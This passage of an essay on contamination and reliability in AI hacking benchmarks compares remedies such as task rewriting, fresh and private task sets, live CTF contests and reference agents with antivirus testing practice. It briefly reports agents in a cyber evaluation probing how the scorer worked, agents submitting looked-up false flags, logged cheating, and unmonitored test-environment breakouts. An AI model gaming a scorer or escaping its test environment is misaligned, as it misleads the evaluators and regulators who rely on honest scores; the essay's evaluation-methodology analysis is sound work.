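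A canary string can be more informative if it appears in only one place. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which introduces a test for discrimination by AI agents, describes a single canary for both its public files and its private tasks. If a model reproduces it, the tester can't conclude that the private tasks leaked without knowing whether the model's developers had access to the public files. Using a separate string for each set would avoid this problem.

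Canaries work poorly for CTF challenges because competitors publish write-ups before anyone turns the challenges into a benchmark. Those write-ups don't contain the canary in the benchmark's files, so a model can know many of the solutions without having seen the canary. Angulo and colleagues call this kind of leak derivative contamination. Even when a model does know the canary, that doesn't show whether it remembered the solution to a particular challenge.

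*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a more quantitative alternative, in which the benchmark's creators rephrase the questions so that the wording carries a hidden statistical pattern. In experiments with small models trained from scratch, the pattern was easier to detect in models that had seen the benchmark more often and in those whose scores had risen more. But the watermark would not carry over to other people's write-ups either.

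### Changing the task but not the flaw

Benkraouda and colleagues recommend altering each challenge so that the same flaw appears in an unfamiliar form, instead of comparing old challenges with new ones. If an agent does much worse on the altered version, it may have relied on recognising the original.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a program that rewrites CTF challenges written in Python. It can rename functions and variables, insert useless code or scramble the whole program, and it runs a reference solution to confirm that each version is still solvable. They tested 13 model configurations on 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode, with five runs of each version:

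| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names changed | 97.3% |
| Several kinds of useless code inserted | 64.0% |
| Names changed and useless code inserted | 55.7% |
| Scrambled with an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

Changing the names made almost no difference, so the agents did not need to recognise them. The altered programs took more work to read, so the larger drops are not good evidence of memory. Nearly 98% of all failures occurred when an agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

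The scrambled version also provides some evidence that agents were not simply reciting memorized flags. Scrambling did not change what each program did or the flag it led to, so an agent that had memorized the flag could still have submitted it. Agents almost always solved three trivial challenges by just running the program. If those three account for nearly all the easy successes, agents solved the other 13 only about 12% of the time. Few agents can have been reciting flags, although they might still have remembered methods that the scrambling made harder to apply.

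Benkraouda and colleagues changed only the names and descriptions of challenges. They tested each model on the challenges it had already solved once, so every baseline score was 100%. On picoCTF, scores fell by at most 5 points. On NYU CTF Bench, Opus 4.7 lost 7.7 points, while GPT-5 lost 30 points with new names and 25 with new descriptions.

Some of this drop would have occurred even without the changes, because an agent with a 50% chance of solving a challenge may succeed the first time and fail the second. When a retest includes only challenges the agent has already solved, its average can't rise and will probably fall. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a similar error in contamination tests and avoids it by choosing which items to leak before seeing any results. Benkraouda and colleagues could have estimated the effect by rerunning the original challenges.

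Remembered flags don't explain the pattern either. The models had recited flags from picoCTF but hardly any from NYU CTF Bench, yet their scores fell more on NYU CTF Bench. Its challenges are harder, so the models' first successes there probably depended more on luck.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a better control in their study of SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the tasks, renamed and reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The scores of three models fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but only on 300 tasks chosen because they showed the strongest signs of leakage.

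Chen and colleagues then made the same kinds of changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) in each version, which suggests that the changes did not make the tasks much harder. The evidence is limited because 19 is a small number. On the old tasks, the changes had lowered the model's odds of success by 37%. An equal reduction on the new tasks would have meant about six fewer solves, and chance could hide part of a loss that small.

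The drop on the old tasks may also reflect general familiarity with the software. An agent that knows where the popular web framework Django keeps its files can work faster on any Django bug, including a new one. An attacker would benefit from this knowledge because real targets keep their familiar names. Altering a vulnerability benchmark this way can therefore keep an agent from using real skill as well as memorized answers.

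Testers also need to know how much altering a task changes its difficulty for a model with no memory of it. Xiao and Cheng compared models' scores on original and reworded questions. On one benchmark, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version, as large a gap as deliberately contaminated models showed. After subtracting the uncontaminated models' gap, Xiao and Cheng detected contamination in six of eight models that had trained on leaked test questions, but in none of the eight that had trained on the reworded questions, because those models had memorized the version meant to be unfamiliar.

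Changing the answer gives stronger evidence about a single solve. If each run has a new random flag, an agent that submits it cannot have recited it from training or copied it from an old write-up. KEX-bench does the same for exploits, which often contain values specific to one machine. It restarts the target with new values, and in all six tests the old exploit output no longer counted, though an agent can still reuse the method.

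KEX-bench also gives a rough idea of how much a remembered exploit could help. Without a public input that triggers the flaw, agents succeeded in 37 of 495 attempts, or 7.5%. When the testers supplied one, agents succeeded in 113 of 495, or 22.8%. An agent that remembered the public input perfectly would have a large advantage, but it would still have to adapt the input to the new target, and most attempts failed even when the input was supplied.

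## Which antivirus remedies work for AI agents, and which do not?

Testing on newer material suits AI agents better than it suited antivirus products, and private test sets can keep answers out of training data. Regularly replacing old tasks takes more work for AI agents, because each hacking task takes hours to prepare, whereas antivirus testers didn't have to create new malware. Live contests supply unseen tasks, but their human players now use AI too, which spoils the comparison between agents and people. None of these remedies keeps a test difficult. By May 2026 the best models could solve almost all the longest tasks in a private set belonging to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute.

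### Tasks newer than the model

Laboratories had to freeze antivirus products to test them on newer malware, and vendors objected that no customer used a product that way. A language model doesn't need to be frozen, because it stops learning from the internet once its developer finishes training it. A task written after its knowledge cutoff therefore tests the same model that customers use.

Developers sometimes change a model without renaming it, so testers need to record the exact version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network with industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The version AISI tested first never completed it. Testers also have to take the developer's word for the cutoff, so Angulo and colleagues enter "unknown" for this kind of contamination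 in a sample disclosure record.

An agent with web search is more like an antivirus product that updates every hour. Some organisers base challenges on technology newer than the models, but search weakens this defence, according to *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player whose team won Australia's largest CTF contest several times. Cutting off internet access stops agents from looking up answers, but it also stops them from doing ordinary research, such as reading the manual for a new technology.

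Searching can also lead an agent to false answers. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), whose institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs the beginners' contest picoCTF, give an example in *Skill or Shortcut?*. Several players in the 2026 contest reported that their agents had found invented flags on websites claiming to have the answers, and had submitted them without checking. Testers could plant false flags on purpose, because an agent that submits one has almost certainly searched for the answer.

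Another option is to give agents internet access but keep the answers offline. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), agents assess whether vulnerabilities in the software supply chain, the outside components that programs rely on, are exploitable. Security experts worked out every answer by hand instead of copying it from a public source. *VEX-Bench* also removes each project's version history, which might have revealed answers. Agents can read about a vulnerability online without finding the experts' verdict. This protection takes expert time for every task and ends if anyone publishes the answers.

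A task also stays new only until a model with a later training cutoff appears, as happened with Cybench. To compare an older model with a newer one fairly, testers need tasks from after the newer model's cutoff, so they need more recent tasks each time they add a model with a later cutoff.

### The supply of fresh tasks

Antivirus laboratories could replace their samples often because they had far more than they needed. AV-Comparatives got up to 300,000 a day, or about nine million a month, so it could discard nearly all of them and still have 38,000 for a test.

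Hacking contests produce far fewer tasks. Lee and colleagues found 192 online CTF contests on the tracking site CTFtime between January and August 2025. They confirmed that 45 ran on CTFd, the contest software their system supports, but could not tell what software another 73 used because those had closed their servers or restricted access. The five contests they entered had about 35 challenges each. At that rate, the 45 CTFd contests would have supplied roughly 1,600 challenges in eight months, or about 200 a month.

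Some of those challenges would not keep working as benchmark tasks. When Lee and colleagues prepared the older challenges from NYU CTF Bench, they found problems in 26 of 206, including missing files and setups that did not match the original. A benchmark's maintainers may have to keep a challenge's servers running for years, though the contest's organisers ran them only for a weekend.

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic (November 2026). But each record only describes a vulnerability, and someone has to build a working benchmark task from it.

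CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 hours of work per vulnerability. Detecting a 15-point effect of memory, as in the previous section's example, would take about 260 tasks in each set. At CVE-Bench's rate, each set would take 1,300 to 6,240 hours to build, so a tester who wanted a new one every quarter would need three to 13 full-time employees.

Automation can reduce this work when the source already supplies most of what each task needs. CyberGym could be so large because OSS-Fuzz had already stored a crashing input for each flaw. The drawback is that nearly all its tasks involve memory errors.

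AI models now find thousands of new flaws, which could also become benchmark tasks. But a benchmark made of flaws that Claude found would leave out the flaws it can't find. The WildList may have had the same bias, if vendors' employees mostly reported viruses that their own products already detected.

A program can also generate new tasks by combining standard parts. Angulo and colleagues favour this approach because anyone with the published generator can produce a fresh set. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes a drawback for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In a real network, a document on one machine may reveal how another part of the network is arranged. A generator that assembles the machines separately is unlikely to create such connections, so an agent could do well without having to notice them. An agent could also learn patterns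 that the generator repeats across new tasks.

### Live contests and their human players

A live contest spares the tester most of this work because the organisers write the challenges, run the servers and keep the answers secret until the end. Lee and colleagues recommend giving live results more weight than results on old challenges.

But the contest ends after a day or two, and the tester can't run it again under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues did not have time to repeat each combination of model and agent program often enough for reliable confidence intervals. An antivirus laboratory running a live test has a similar problem when a malicious website disappears, but it can find another one the next day.

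Contests also used to provide a ready-made comparison with people. One reason Ghanem gives for using public challenges, even though their solutions are online, is that hundreds of players have already tried them, and the players' times show how hard each challenge is.

Many of those players now use AI agents. In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for companies' security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had registered at least one account for an agent, according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. Only 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th had therefore done so.

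Hack The Box, which organised the contest, acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results, because strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. The agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, but that is a minimum for AI's contribution, because a player can ask an agent for a solution and submit the flag from a personal account.

An earlier Hack The Box contest, in November 2025, gave the same challenges to AI-assisted and human-only teams. Overall, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69, although the AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Teams chose their own tools, so differences in skill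 may explain part of the gap. Hack The Box sells training for both people and AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the two work best together.

The picoCTF results changed more abruptly. Kearns and colleagues give these figures for the hard challenges and the leading teams:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 88% | 81% | 100% |
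| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Median time until someone solved a hard challenge | about 40 min | about 40 min | 5 min |

In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved everything, so only their finishing times separated them. The contest had saturated for people as well.

The organisers did not record who used AI, but they considered other explanations. When solutions leaked in the past, lower-ranked teams produced a burst of late solves. In 2026 the fast solves began within minutes of the opening, before anyone had much time to share answers, so a leak is unlikely. Kearns and colleagues also say the challenges were as hard as before. This is weaker evidence, because difficulty is usually judged by how long people take. AI is the most likely cause, but we can't tell from the data how much of the change is due to AI.

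This makes human solve times unreliable for benchmark builders. A challenge that would have taken a team 40 minutes in 2025 might take a team with an agent five minutes in 2026. A benchmark that rates difficulty by the time to first solve, as Cybench does, would then rate the challenge at five minutes instead of 40. An AI model that solved it would look less capable than it is, because the builder would in effect be comparing it with other AI models.

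Contests held before AI tools became common give more reliable human solve times, but models may have trained on their solutions. New contests have tasks the models haven't seen, but the contestants may have used AI. A tester who wants both unseen tasks and a human comparison has to recruit people and watch them work.

Banning AI is unlikely to restore the old comparison in open online contests. *The CTF scene is dead* argues that players ignore such bans and that organisers can hardly enforce them. It also reports that Plaid CTF, one of the best-regarded contests, no longer runs, and that challenge writers have less reason to spend weeks on something an agent will solve in minutes. This is one disappointed player's view, but if it is right, AI may also reduce the supply of good new challenges. Kearns and colleagues expect serious competition to move to classrooms and local events, where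 people can see how their rivals work. Such events would give more reliable human times, but from far fewer players.

### Private test sets

AISI began commissioning its own CTF challenges before it adapted public ones. Its main collection now has 96 tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest to an expert with more than ten years' experience. Two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI has also built cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines.

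Irregular has a private challenge set that it designed to stay out of training data. Axios reported in July 2026 that US federal agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card lists outside cyber evaluations by Irregular, CAISI and AISI in its contents. Three evaluators provide better evidence than one, but they may not be fully independent, since Irregular also helped build AISI's tasks. If Irregular's and AISI's tasks share a style, a model that does well on one set will probably do well on the other. Agreement between their results would then be weaker evidence, as it was when several antivirus products used the same engine.

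An evaluator who writes private tasks has no existing record of how long people take to complete them. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few measured times for the six longest tasks, which matter most for judging the best models. Cyber ranges also take a long time to build. Ghanem suggests that good ones are scarce partly because the people who could make them are busy defending real networks.

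Running tests on a range is cheap compared with building one. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt on a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, or about $850 for ten. Evaluators will therefore be tempted to reuse an expensive range for as long as possible.

Private tasks become less private with repeated use. To test a closed model, the evaluator normally sends the task to the developer's computers, and a developer that kept the text could later train on it. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator may struggle to check that the developer complied. Evaluators have more control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI tested these models without using the original developers' services, so the test need not have sent those developers any tasks.

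Scores also reveal information about the tasks, even if the tasks stay secret. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of solving any of 70 private tasks, and releases the one that scores highest. With one attempt per task, the winner would score about 59% on average by chance alone. Repeating the attempts would shrink this advantage, but the developer would still be choosing a model partly for its fit to those particular tasks. Evaluators can reduce this effect by testing fewer versions, reporting only broad results or keeping a second set of tasks for the final model.

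A private test may be at risk from the agents taking it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a cyber evaluation tried to learn how its scorer worked.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Antivirus vendors check the samples they missed because finding an error can raise their score, but an evaluator that expects to reuse its tasks for years can't share them after every test. Outsiders found the grading errors in CVE-Bench because they could inspect the benchmark. An evaluator could get some of that outside checking by publishing each private task once it has a replacement.

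Secrecy also doesn't keep the tasks hard. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five.

AISI limits each attempt on these tasks to 2.5 million tokens. It says that without the limit, models succeed so often that it can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. Its current ranges may also soon stop distinguishing between the best models, because nobody defends the simulated networks and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI is therefore planning ranges with active defenders. Antivirus testers faced the same problem when even fresh samples produced scores near 100%.

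### Keeping a trend when the tasks change

Refreshing the tasks makes it harder to measure progress. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) objects that new test sets quickly enter training data, so none lasts long enough to follow models over time. A tester can get around this by running an old agent again in each round, as in this invented example:

| Agent | Round one | Round two |
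|---|---|---|
| Old reference agent | 60% | 45% |
| New agent | – | 55% |

The old agent scored 15 points lower on the second set than on the first, even though it hadn't changed, so the second set was harder. On that set, the new agent scored 10 points higher than the old one. Comparing only the best score from each round would make agents look 5 points worse.

The tester can also estimate how the new agent would have scored in round one. Adding back the 15 points gives 70%. The odds method from the previous section gives almost the same answer. The old agent's odds of success fell 45%, from 1.5 to 0.82. Reversing that drop raises the new agent's odds from 1.22 to 2.24, which is a score of 69%.

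The reference agent must not have seen round one's test set either. Suppose that 10 of its 60 points came from remembered solutions. The second set would then be only 5 points harder, and the new agent's score would convert to 60%, not 70%. Its 10-point lead over the reference agent in round two would still be correct, but comparisons with other agents from round one would be wrong. An agent that scored 65% in round one without remembered solutions would appear worse than the new agent, although it was better.

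The reference agent also has to remain available. Lee and colleagues could not finish one of their comparisons because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An open-weight model is a safer choice because, as AISI points out, its developer can't change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The tester must also keep the agent's tools and spending limit the same.

Each refresh adds some error. With 70 tasks per round, the estimated 15-point change in difficulty has a standard error of about 8 points. After four refreshes of that size, the standard error would be about 17 points if the errors were independent. The reference agent must also score far from 0% and 100%, or its score can't show a change in difficulty. As models improve, testers will need to add newer reference agents and run them alongside the old ones for a round or two.

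Antivirus testers would have found it harder to use a frozen product to measure the difficulty of new samples. The product becomes outdated as malware changes, so its falling score would reflect its age as well as the samples' difficulty. An old AI model also knows less about new software, but basic attack methods probably change more slowly than malware files do.

AISI instead links its results by keeping some tasks the same. When it compared open and closed models in 2026, it used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could include earlier results. On these, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran the full set with a much higher token limit, and each open model still matched the same closed models.

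Common tasks avoid the guesswork about difficulty, but they are also the oldest and the ones evaluators have used most. Only eight of AISI's 70 tasks were at expert level, which leaves little room to measure stronger models. A tester could combine both methods by keeping a small common set and running a reference agent on everything. If the two methods gave different trends, the common tasks might have leaked.

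Human working time is a third scale. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Evaluators can add new tasks to this scale as long as they time experts properly, which means checking whether the experts use AI.

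### When scores are too high or too low

An inflated antivirus score leaves users exposed, because they trust a product that misses new malware. An inflated hacking score has a different effect on each reader:

| Who uses the score | If it is too high | If it is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus buyer | Relies on weak protection | Rejects a good product |
| Regulator judging an AI model | Restricts a model that is less dangerous than it looks | Allows a dangerous model without enough safeguards |
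| Company buying an AI agent to test its defences | Leaves flaws that the agent failed to find | Rejects a useful agent |

Contamination and answer lookup inflate scores. For a regulator, overestimating an agent's ability is usually safer than underestimating it, though it can delay useful models and make later warnings less believable. Overestimating is the more harmful error for a company that wants to find flaws in its own software.

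Low token limits, poor tools and broken tasks push scores down, and these should worry a regulator more. A wealthy attacker would use more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Many earlier models stopped making progress after a modest number of tokens, but AISI, working with Irregular, found that models since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual evaluation limit. With the extra tokens, some solved tasks no model had solved before.

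The two kinds of error can occur in the same test, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. AISI's fixed limit makes its trend comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. AISI also did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. If so, defenders may have less than AISI's estimate of four to seven months before the abilities of today's best closed models become available without safeguards.

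An evaluator needs to report more than one result to serve both regulators and buyers. A regulator needs to know what an agent can do with a large budget and an internet connection, since attackers have both. A buyer who wants to know whether the agent can find new flaws needs a score on unseen tasks that excludes any answers the agent looked up.

AI developers also have different incentives from antivirus vendors, who nearly always want a higher score. An AI developer may want a high score when selling a security tool but a low one when a high score would bring new restrictions. Antivirus testers learned to look for products that did suspiciously well, but AI evaluators also have to check whether a model could have done better.

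### What evaluators disclose

Readers can judge these errors only if the evaluator explains how it ran the test, as AMTSO's standard requires of antivirus laboratories. AI evaluators disclose much less on average. Angulo and colleagues had two outside reviewers examine 38 documents, including developers' system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports on AI models. Only 13% fully described how hard the evaluator had tried to get a good result, including the software version, the budget and the number of attempts. Most of the others gave some of these details. Only one of the 21 documents on tests in which a system could have obtained answers during the run fully explained how the evaluator had prevented or checked for this. No document covered all five kinds of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish.

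These percentages are rough. The reviewers chose the same rating only 65% of the time, and another person settled their disagreements. They also rated only the first capability score in each document, so a system card that opened with a vague general test would have received a poor rating even if it included a well-documented cyber test later. The sample covered AI evaluation generally, not just hacking.

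Some cyber evaluators do better. AISI gives the number of attempts, the token limit and the number of tasks at each level for its open-weight comparison. CAISI has published examples of cheating and reported how often it found cheating in its logs. Readers can therefore see how both handled important sources of error, but outsiders still can't inspect AISI's private tasks.

Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a short form with every score. It covers the groups of tasks tested, the effort spent on getting good results, the controls against each kind of contamination and whether others can generate new tasks. Evaluators may answer "unknown", which is more honest than leaving the question out. In one sample record, an evaluator reports that it disconnected the network and read the transcripts, but did not monitor whether the system had broken out of its test environment. Under the proposed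 rules, its claim that it stopped the system from looking up answers therefore counts only as "unknown".

The form would make omissions obvious, but the evaluator fills it in after the test and nobody checks the answers. AMTSO's procedure is stronger because the laboratory files its plan before the test and an assessor checks compliance afterwards. Filing a plan before an AI test would make it harder to choose a favourable token limit or drop awkward tasks after seeing the results. AI evaluators could adopt both practices without publishing their private tasks by letting an assessor see the model versions, spending limits and logs in confidence.
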